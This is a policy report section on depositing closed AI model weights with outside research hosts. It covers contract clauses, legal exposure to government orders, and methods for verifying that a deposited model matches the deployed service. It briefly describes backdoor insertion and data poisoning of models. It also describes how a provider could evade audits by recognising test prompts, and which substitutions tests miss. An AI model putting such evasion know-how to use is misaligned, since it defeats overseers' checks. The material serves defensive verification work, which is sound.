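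### Breaches, deletion and audits

Most of the remaining terms are routine, and Hurel and colleagues' list covers many of them. The deadlines here are only suggestions.

| Clause | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Security check | An outside assessor approves the host before the weights arrive |
| Breach notice | The host reports a suspected theft within 24 hours |
| Dangerous findings | Researchers tell the developer about a dangerous ability within 72 hours |
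| Expiry | Accounts close when a project ends, and the host checks for unused ones every month |
| Deletion | The host destroys the weights, altered versions and backups within 30 days of the deposit ending |
| Audit | An independent auditor inspects the machines and logs without showing researchers' queries to the developer |

Deletion could conflict with a university's duty to keep research records, which normally lasts at least three years after a federal grant ends. The agreement could let the host keep the activations behind published results in encrypted storage after destroying the weights. The developer would also have to trust that no other copies exist, because an auditor can check only the known ones.

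Tlaie and Farrell recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and time limits, but warn against weakening protection for whistleblowers. US law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The agreement should mention this right. It should also include the protection that Hurel and colleagues propose for good-faith research, so that a developer could not sue someone for finding a fault through an approved experiment.

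### Points that courts have yet to decide

No US court appears to have ruled on whether the weights of a large AI model are a trade secret. The trade secrets that Linwei Ding stole from Google concerned chips and software. No court appears to have considered a secret that its owner placed with an outside host so that hundreds of people could experiment on it. A judge might accept the host's controls as reasonable measures to protect the secret, or might doubt that they were because the developer let so many people work with something so valuable.

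The status of activations is even less certain. A developer could argue that they are secret because they come from secret weights, but a researcher could reply that the activations from a single prompt have no economic value. The developer would have a stronger case if a competitor obtained activations from millions of prompts, because those could help the competitor train an imitation.

The deposit agreement could avoid some of this uncertainty by making all activations confidential until the host approved their release. But a contract binds only its parties, so if a competitor got the activations from somebody else, a court would still have to decide whether they were a trade secret.

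## Checking that the deposited model is the deployed model

A deposit agreement can require the developer to deliver the same model it sells, but the host needs a way to check. The developer might send the wrong version by mistake, or send one from which it had removed an embarrassing fault. Research on either version could mislead people about the product.

The host has to check both that the deposited file contains the weights the developer runs in production and that the public service behaves as those weights would on their own. A developer can deposit the right file and still run a service that behaves differently, because the service adds a system prompt (standing instructions users don't normally see), filters that block some requests, and sometimes a router that sends easy questions to a cheaper model. The developer may also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely.

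A deployed model can also behave differently from the deposited one by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure faults degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. A perfect copy of the weights would not have had these faults.

A researcher studying how a model keeps track of variables needs only the right weights. She also needs evidence about the deployed service if she wants to claim that a commercial product treats conservatives and liberals differently.

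### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and advertised that one of the models, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second. But Meta mentioned only in the announcement's small print that it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it offered for download.

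LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. It then tested the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions, and blamed some users' poor results on cloud companies that had not yet set the models up properly.

Trask and colleagues cite a related finding by Singh and colleagues (2025) that, before the Llama 4 release, Meta tried 27 private variants on the site and then published the best score.

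Outsiders could settle the dispute over Maverick because anyone could download the published weights and compare them with the version on LMArena. With a closed model, only a host with a deposited copy could make that comparison.

### A hash published at release

The simplest check on the file uses a hash, the short number that changes if anyone alters the data. It would take four steps:

1. On the day of release, the developer runs a standard program over the weights file and gets a hash of 256 binary digits.
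2. It publishes the hash, which reveals nothing useful about the weights.
3. When the deposit arrives, the host runs the same program. At 1 gigabyte per second, a 2-terabyte file takes about 33 minutes.
4. If the two hashes match, the host has the file that the developer hashed.

The date matters. If the developer publishes the hash at release and later deposits a cleaned-up version, the hashes will not match.

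A legitimately compressed copy would fail the check too. Converting a model from two bytes per parameter to one changes almost the whole file, and therefore the hash, though the model may behave nearly the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar conversion lowered Llama 3 70B's MMLU exam score only from 78.2% to 77.8%. Even splitting a file differently across GPUs changes the hash.

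The developer could solve this by depositing the original weights, the conversion program and a hash for each version it serves. The host would run the program and check that each output matches its hash. This works only if the conversion gives exactly the same result every time. Hashing each block of weights separately would prevent false alarms when someone repackages the file without changing the weights.

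A matching hash cannot show which file the developer's servers load. A developer could publish the hash of one model and sell access to another.

### Attestation of the production servers

Attestation, in which a chip issues a signed report about the software it runs, could link the deposited file to the deployed service. The developer's program would hash the weights as it loaded them and include the hash in the report. Before sending a question, a customer's software could compare that hash with the one published at release.

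The customer would also have to encrypt her connection with a key included in the report, so that only the machine that issued the report could read her question. Otherwise, the developer could show her a report from a server running the deposited model and answer her question from a different one.

If the system prompt, filters and router are inside the attested software, the attestation report can cover them too, but someone still has to establish what the software does. Trask and colleagues point out that when the source code is public, one honest person can expose a substitute by rebuilding the software and publishing a mismatch. A developer that keeps its serving code secret would need an independent auditor to do this.

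Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust defence against a provider that swaps models in software, but only if providers adopt it. In their test, running a small Llama model in an enclave on one H100 reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

No leading developer appears to attest its whole public service in this way. The attestation would have to cover every server, including any whose chips lack suitable enclaves. A developer also has physical access to the machines it owns, so it could try to forge a report through a hardware attack. Attestation would therefore be much better evidence against careless or ordinary cheating than against a developer determined to deceive its host.

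### Comparing answers from the host and the public service

The host can test the service with very little help from the developer by sending the same prompts to its own copy and to the public API. Two copies of the same model can give different answers, so the host cannot simply check that the answers match. Models normally choose words partly at random, and small rounding differences can change an answer even when the model always chooses the likeliest next word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model that always chose the likeliest next word gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of one prompt.

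The host therefore has to compare patterns across many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test for this. The host starts by assuming that both sets of answers come from the same distribution, then uses the test to look for evidence against that assumption.

For each prompt, the tester collects several answers from each source. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The tester then calculates:

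difference = average similarity within the host's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the sources are the same, the result should be close to zero. To decide how large a result is suspicious, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the result, repeating this many times. The test flags the service if the real result is larger than 95% of the random ones, so an honest service has a 5% chance of being flagged by mistake.

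In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt from each source. The test detected changes such as compression and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. They then audited 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. One company's version of Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

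These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the companies have had more than two years to change their services. They still show that a model's name is weak evidence of what a customer gets. A flagged service may not have cheated, because the test cannot distinguish different weights from different software used to run the model.

### Better tests since 2024

A provider can weaken the test by replacing only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when 20% of answers came from a compressed copy. For smaller models, it usually missed the compression even when every answer came from one. Gao and colleagues' median is therefore too optimistic for some models.

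Some of the stronger tests require the tester to have the weights, which a deposit provides. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API's answers with those of a local reference model to check for compression, fine-tuning and complete replacement. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is also designed to tolerate legitimate differences in settings.

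API-TAIL calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Legitimate changes, such as a higher temperature (which makes word choices more random), tend to shift all the answers together. The test adjusts for that shift and counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the model's normal level. Too many outliers suggest that another model wrote some of the answers.

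The test's highest false-alarm rate across 26 ordinary services was 6.9%. The table shows how often the test caught a service that claimed to run the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, under normal user settings, but answered some requests with another model.

| Substitute | 5% of 200 requests | 10% of 200 | 25% of 200 | 10% of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
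| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, run by an outside company | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying for a host, because a developer might well answer some requests with its own previous release, and the test almost never detected this. It detected the previous release much more often when an outside company ran it, which suggests that the way the developer served the model hid the difference.

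Hidden reasoning is another difficulty. Many leading closed models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary. Without the full text, the host cannot calculate exactly how likely the model was to give the visible answer.

Other tests need only text from both sides. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. It detected most complete substitutions among 16 open and closed models, but for some models it also flagged a minor change in settings. Miao and colleagues stress that they test how a service behaves, not which weights it uses.

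The choice of score also affects which claim a test checks. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a score based on the answers' exact likelihoods raised an alarm in every session where only the temperature had changed. A classifier trained to recognise models was mostly unaffected by such changes. A host would want to use the classifier to check which model was answering, and the likelihoods to check whether the developer had changed the model's settings.

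### If the developer helps

Karvonen and colleagues propose a much more precise check that needs the developer's cooperation. A model's random word choices depend on a starting number called a seed. If the developer gives the host the seed for an answer, the host can predict nearly every word. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, despite rounding differences. The method detected severe compression of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

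The method worked less well when the two sides used different chips. For one Qwen model, it could not reliably detect a small increase in sampling temperature until Karvonen and colleagues changed how they combined the scores. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, so a host would have to repeat the tests on a frontier model.

The developer could also send a compact summary of the activations behind an answer. The host would run the same text through its copy and compare the two summaries, which can reveal within two tokens that the deployed model has been severely compressed. But matching activations show only that the text passed through the right model, not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheating provider would save little, since it would have to run the correct model anyway. That should deter a company trying to cut costs, but not a developer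 that wants to hide a fault and can afford to run two models.

### What 200 prompts could show

Suppose a host sends 200 everyday prompts to the public service and scores the answers with its deposited copy. It is worried that the developer answers 10% of requests with an older model. Assume the test would catch this 69% of the time, as it did for the previous Qwen release run by an outside company, and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Before testing, the host thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer is doing it. (That starting figure is invented.)

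| Result | Chance that the developer is substituting the older model |
|---|---|
| The test finds nothing | 1.7% |
| The test flags the service | 42% |
| Two independent tests both flag it | 91% |

After one alarm, the developer is still more likely to be honest than not, so the host should ask about its settings before accusing it. A second alarm is much stronger evidence if false alarms happen at random. However, if an unusual but legitimate setting caused the first alarm, it would probably cause the second too.

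A clean result is weak evidence about rare behaviour. If the service treated one prompt in 1,000 differently, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 200 prompts was affected. Even if the host could recognise every difference and found none, it could say with 95% confidence only that the service treated fewer than 1.5% of such prompts differently.

All these figures hold only if the developer treats the host like any other customer. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise test questions and use the correct model only for those. The host's 200 answers would then match perfectly, while other customers got a cheaper model, different filters or a version with a fault the developer wanted to hide.

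The host could make its traffic harder to recognise by using realistic prompts, spreading them over several weeks and sending them from ordinary accounts. It could also ask volunteers to share real conversations. But no number of prompts would reveal special treatment of a customer whose conversations the host never saw. An attestation checked by every customer's software would be stronger evidence, and so would an embedded evaluator's inspection of the developer's routing code.

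### How often to refresh the deposit

A successful comparison can soon go out of date. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 of the 24 services they checked failed a test of the model's identity. They caution that a service that passes may change afterwards.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues measured how often commercial services change the models they serve. They looked for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two words, because even a tiny change to the weights can make one more likely than the other. They then sent up to five such prompts a day, three times each, to 53 services. Over 23 days, eight services showed lasting changes. One operator's public log confirmed that the operator had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

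The sample consisted of inexpensive services, so the rate may differ for flagship models. Even hourly checks would have cost an average of only 52 cents per service per year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning from one token of output per request, if the API returns log-probabilities. A host could therefore check for changes every day and ask for a new deposit only when it needed one.

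| What the developer changed | What the host needs |
|---|---|
| The weights | A new deposit and its hash |
| The compression | The new conversion program and a hash of the result |
| The system prompt, filters or routing | The new text, software or rules |

No published standard appears to specify how often a developer should refresh a deposit. Updating the deposit whenever the weights change makes more sense than a fixed schedule, because a quarterly deposit could be out of date after a week. At Anthropic's recent pace, its Opus models alone would require about five deposits a year, each with its own delivery and tests of the host's software. Smaller updates between named releases would require more.

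If a host cannot keep up with model updates, researchers can still use its outdated copy for much the same research as a retired model, but not to show that the current model is safe. They can also look for faults in the old copy and try the same prompts on the current service. If the service still fails, the finding applies to it too. Otherwise, the developer may have fixed the underlying problem or only added a filter, and researchers cannot tell which from the old weights.

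Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Researchers who publish work based on a deposit could do the same by reporting the hash of the weights and the dates on which the public service matched them.

### If someone alters the host's copy

The host's copy could also be altered after delivery. An intruder or dishonest administrator might damage the model to discredit the research, or remove evidence of a backdoor before anyone found it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls attacks that reduce a model's abilities "sabotage" and attacks that make the model serve the attacker "subversion", for example through a backdoor or a hidden loyalty that needs no trigger.

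Banerjee and Aarne argue that preventing tampering with models gets too little attention compared with preventing theft, and that it has no equivalent of RAND's security levels. They expect most attackers to poison training data instead of editing finished weights. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

A host can detect changes to its weights more easily than a developer can find poisoned data, because the host knows what its file should be. It can compare the weights with the release hash every time it loads them. The trusted hash must be kept somewhere the host's administrators cannot change it, such as a public website. Researchers will also fine-tune the weights for legitimate reasons, so the host should store each altered version separately, with its own hash and a record of who made it.

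Checking the file cannot detect changes made to the weights once they are in memory, or to the software that reports the results. An attacker could leave the weights untouched and alter the software to return false activations. To catch this, the developer and host could regularly run a few agreed prompts on their own copies and compare summaries of the activations, as Karvonen and colleagues propose for checking commercial services. The host should mix these prompts with ordinary work so that altered software could not easily recognise them. The host would not have to show the developer any researcher's experiment.

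If someone had inserted a backdoor before the developer calculated the release hash, both copies would contain it and every comparison would match. Researchers would have to examine the model itself to find it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing the model's behaviour and searching its weights for malicious patterns, though they consider both methods underdeveloped. A host that blocked access to the weights would have to search them on researchers' behalf.

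## Whether a government could compel the host to hand over the weights

A deposit gives governments a second organisation to serve with an order. The confidentiality promised in the host's contract with the developer would not excuse the host from obeying a valid legal order. Some orders also forbid the recipient to tell anyone, so the developer may never find out about an order served on the host, whereas it would at least know about one served on itself.

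No court appears to have ordered a third-party host to give a government the weights of a closed model, so how far each law reaches mostly has to be inferred from the wording of statutes and from cases about other kinds of data.

### Copying the model, using it or cutting others off

A government might want a copy of the weights to run on its own machines. It might only want to use the model where it is hosted, by prompting or fine-tuning it. Or it might want to stop others from using the model. Whether the host could comply depends on who can decrypt the weights.

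| Demand | Host with the key | Host without the key, weights in storage | Host without the key, model running in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Can comply | Can supply only an encrypted file | Can supply only encrypted data, unless somebody attacks the hardware |
| Use of the model | Can comply | Cannot comply | Can comply only if it controls who may run experiments |
| Denial of access to others | Can comply | Can comply | Can comply |

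The enclave is weaker protection against a government than against a dishonest administrator, because a government could order the host to unlock the server room and let government technicians attack the machine for as long as they needed. Any host could also obey an order to switch off its machines, whatever encryption it used.

A government could also order the host to change its software. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write a program that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful. A similar order might require a host to install a program that copied the weights. Attestation would help because the developer would not release the key to an altered program. The developer would also learn of the change from the failed check, even if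 the host had to stay silent.

### Powers in the United States

| Power | Who may use it | Could it reach deposited weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena in an investigation | Prosecutors with a grand jury, and many agencies | Yes, if the weights are relevant to the investigation |
| Subpoena in a lawsuit | Either side | Yes, but a judge can limit it to protect trade secrets |
| Search warrant | Police and federal agents, with a judge's approval | Yes, if the weights are evidence of a crime |
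| National security letter | The FBI, without a judge | No, it covers basic records about customers |
| Foreign intelligence orders | Intelligence agencies, supervised by a special court | Probably not, because they mainly concern communications and foreign agents |
| Defense Production Act | The president and the agencies he chooses | Use is plausible, a copy is doubtful |

Subpoenas and warrants are for collecting evidence. An agency investigating a fraud might obtain the weights of a model used in it, but would struggle to justify running the model for intelligence work afterwards. A judge might also let an expert examine the weights at the host instead of requiring the host to hand them over. In copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' experts inspected training data on a secure computer.

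In the United States, police can get a warrant to search the host even if it is not suspected of a crime. In *Zurcher v Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that police with a warrant could search a student newspaper's office for photographs of a crime that other people had committed.

National security letters and foreign intelligence orders are a greater threat to researchers' privacy than to the weights. The FBI could use a national security letter to learn who held an account at the host, and could forbid the host to mention the request. Under a foreign intelligence order, intelligence agencies might also obtain a foreign researcher's messages, possibly including her prompts.

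The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely basis for demanding the model itself. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the president can require companies to put government orders first when national defence needs them. Commerce Department rules let a supplier decline an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms. A host that never sells copies of weights would have a good argument against supplying one, but a weaker argument against running an agency's experiments, since it already runs experiments for others. The Act also protects companies from damages claims for obeying an order, so the developer probably could not sue the host for complying.

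Congress or an agency could create new powers. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a US government report on open-weight models, lists licences for firms with access to weights as one possible restriction. If such a rule covered hosts, an agency could end a deposit by withdrawing the host's licence.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

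In February 2026, the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

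On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. In *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, Copp and Duncan report that a defence official said the Act would ensure the Pentagon could use Anthropic "regardless of if they want to or not".

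Specialists doubted that the Act went that far. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told AP that no government had used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The government does not appear to have carried out its threat. Instead, on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

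The California court ruled on 27 August that the designation it was reviewing was unlawful. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. It also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products for Pentagon work, but this ruling does not exclude the company from the rest of the government.

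On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one covering every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

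The Commerce Department lifted the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Before that, it had let Anthropic release Mythos to organisations the government had approved.

The government did not demand a copy of the weights in any of these public threats or orders. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the two restrictions, and the powers the government actually used were powers to exclude. Encryption protects best against a demand for a copy, so it would have done little to protect a host in this dispute.

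The dispute also shows how little control a developer has once its model runs elsewhere. Claude reached classified users through Amazon's top-secret cloud and a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could neither enforce its restrictions technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. But the Pentagon spent months trying to change the contract, which suggests it thought the restrictions had some effect.

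The appeals court's reasoning could count against a developer that keeps a veto. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. An agency that relied on a deposited model might likewise call the developer's key a security risk.

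### Notices under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can issue several kinds of secret order if a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, approves. One kind, a technical capability notice, requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with warrants. The Act defines such operators so broadly that a host that let researchers log in remotely and stored their messages might count as one.

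The notice does not itself authorise anyone to take the weights. An equipment interference warrant, which permits official hacking, could do so more directly because it can cover any information on a machine, not just communications. A national security notice can require an operator to provide services that help an intelligence agency do its work, so it looks like the most plausible way to demand use of a model, though no court appears to have tested that reading. The minister must consider any of these orders necessary and proportionate.

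A technical capability notice can require an operator to remove encryption only if the operator applied it or someone applied it on the operator's behalf. A British host would therefore be in a better position if the developer encrypted the weights for its own protection and kept the key.

In early 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had issued Apple a notice demanding access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. A British university hosting the weights could not protect them by moving abroad, but it could end the research service.

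### The European Commission and Article 92

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Refusal can lead to a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

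This wording could plausibly cover white-box access. It does not mention handing over a copy, and a court might think a copy excessive if the Commission could run its tests on the developer's machines. The duty also falls on the model's provider, normally the developer, and not on a research host. A developer could comply by letting the Commission's experts work at a European deposit.

A member state's own police and intelligence laws are therefore a greater threat to deposited weights than Article 92. These laws would apply to a host on the state's territory, and they differ from country to country.

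### China's National Intelligence Law

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies can ask for that help without first going to a court. Obstructing their work can lead to 15 days' detention, or to prosecution in serious cases.

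Foreign governments often read this law as imposing an unlimited duty to hand over data. Chinese officials dispute that reading, and some legal scholars think the wording is too vague to establish such a duty. The disagreement would matter little in practice to a host in China, which would be unlikely to get a court to block a demand from the security services. The law plausibly covers both the weights and use of the model, so a US developer should assume that the Chinese state could obtain anything the developer deposited there in readable form.

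### Keeping the key abroad or dividing it

Leaving the decryption key with somebody in another country does not protect the weights if the host can get the key back by asking. US courts generally order people to produce whatever they control, wherever it is. In the 1980s, they fined the Bank of Nova Scotia more than $1.8 million for delaying the production of records from its Caribbean branches to a grand jury, although local secrecy laws restricted disclosure. The key holder would have to be independent of both the host and the developer, and have no staff or property in the country whose orders it was meant to resist.

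Several trustees could also share the key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, a computer splits a key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them are enough to rebuild it, while fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. A government would then need *k* pieces to decrypt the weights. But if trustees holding *n* − *k* + 1 pieces withhold them, nobody can rebuild the key.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each trustee has a 10% chance of having to surrender its piece and a separate 10% chance of having to withhold it. Suppose also that the trustees' risks are independent and that governments share the pieces they obtain.

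| Pieces needed | Governments can rebuild the key | Orders stop everyone from rebuilding it |
|---|---|---|
| The only piece | 10% | 10% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five pieces protects very well against copying but lets any one trustee's government stop the research. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise, provided the trustees are in countries that do not routinely cooperate on intelligence. Five trustees in closely allied countries would be much less independent than the table assumes.

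A split key, like any encryption of stored weights, stops protecting them once the model runs on an ordinary server. The trustees would therefore have to send their pieces of the key only to an enclave that had passed attestation, and the weights would then be only as secure as the enclave.

### Deleting the weights or fighting the order

A contract might require the host to destroy the weights as soon as a government asked for them. In the United States, anyone who did this to obstruct a federal investigation could face up to 20 years in prison. It would be safer to give the host a key that expired every week unless the trustees renewed it. The trustees could stop renewing it when a government first threatened the host, before anyone received an order. A court might still order them to keep renewing it, and if the government only wanted to deny others access, letting the key expire would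 achieve that.

The contract could also require the host to challenge orders that may be unlawful. The EU's standard contract for sending personal data abroad obliges recipients to check whether a government demand is lawful, to challenge it if they have reasonable grounds, and to tell the sender about it if the law allows. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court to challenge a government order to suspend its services. A university acting as host would need the developer to pay its legal costs, because few universities could afford years of litigation against their own government.

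A legal challenge may also come too late. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company had offered evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the Pentagon's needs during an active conflict. A free research service could show even less financial harm.

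### A host with diplomatic protection

An international organisation could offer stronger legal protection than any contract. Under a 1946 convention, the United Nations' premises are inviolable, so national police cannot enter without its consent. Its property is immune from search and requisition, and its archives, including documents it holds but does not own, are inviolable wherever they are. Weights on its servers would plausibly count as archives, though no court appears to have considered the question.

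CERN, the physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, has similar protection under its own treaties and already runs a large computing centre for scientists from many countries. Estonia has a narrower arrangement with Luxembourg, which hosts backup copies of Estonian government data in a data centre it has agreed to treat much like an embassy.

This protection has gaps. In the 1980s the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that documents the International Tin Council had knowingly given to outsiders were no longer part of its protected archives. Results that a host had sent to researchers would probably lose protection too. In the United States, the president decides which organisations receive immunity under the main statute and can revoke it, so the immunity would be weak protection against the president's own administration.

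Immunity also does not require anyone to supply the organisation. According to press reports, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him in 2025, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. A developer's government could similarly use export controls to block new deposits, or order the developer to stop helping with an existing one.

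No international organisation appears to have offered to hold closed weights. Creating one for this purpose would probably take years of negotiation, and its member governments would have to agree on who could use the models.

### If the government can already reach the developer

Supporters of a domestic host can argue that compulsion is a weak objection to it. The US government does not need a university to put pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, since both companies are within its jurisdiction and have newer models than any deposit is likely to contain. Anthropic's experience supports this view, because the government put pressure on the company directly, without a third-party host.

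This argument is mostly right for a US model at a US host, but the host may be easier to pressure than the developer. Anthropic had the money to sue and a chief executive willing to refuse in public. A university that depends on federal grants might comply sooner. An agency could also go to the host to keep the developer from finding out. Developer-held keys and attestation would reduce both risks, because the host could not decrypt the weights and hand them over without the developer's knowledge.

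The argument fails when the host is in another country. If OpenAI deposited a model at a British university, the British government would gain power over a physical copy and the people looking after it. Britain can address some orders to companies abroad, but it could enforce an order much more easily against a university in London than against servers in Texas. The two governments might also make conflicting demands. For example, the US government could tell OpenAI to end foreign access while the British government told the university to keep the model running.

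The risk a host adds depends on where the developer already keeps its weights. If a cloud company runs the same model in a London data centre, Britain already has a copy in its jurisdiction, so a second copy at a British university adds less risk. A developer choosing a foreign host should start with countries where it already stores that model, and should not give the host the decryption key. In a country where it has no copies, it should deposit a model only if it could tolerate the government having it.
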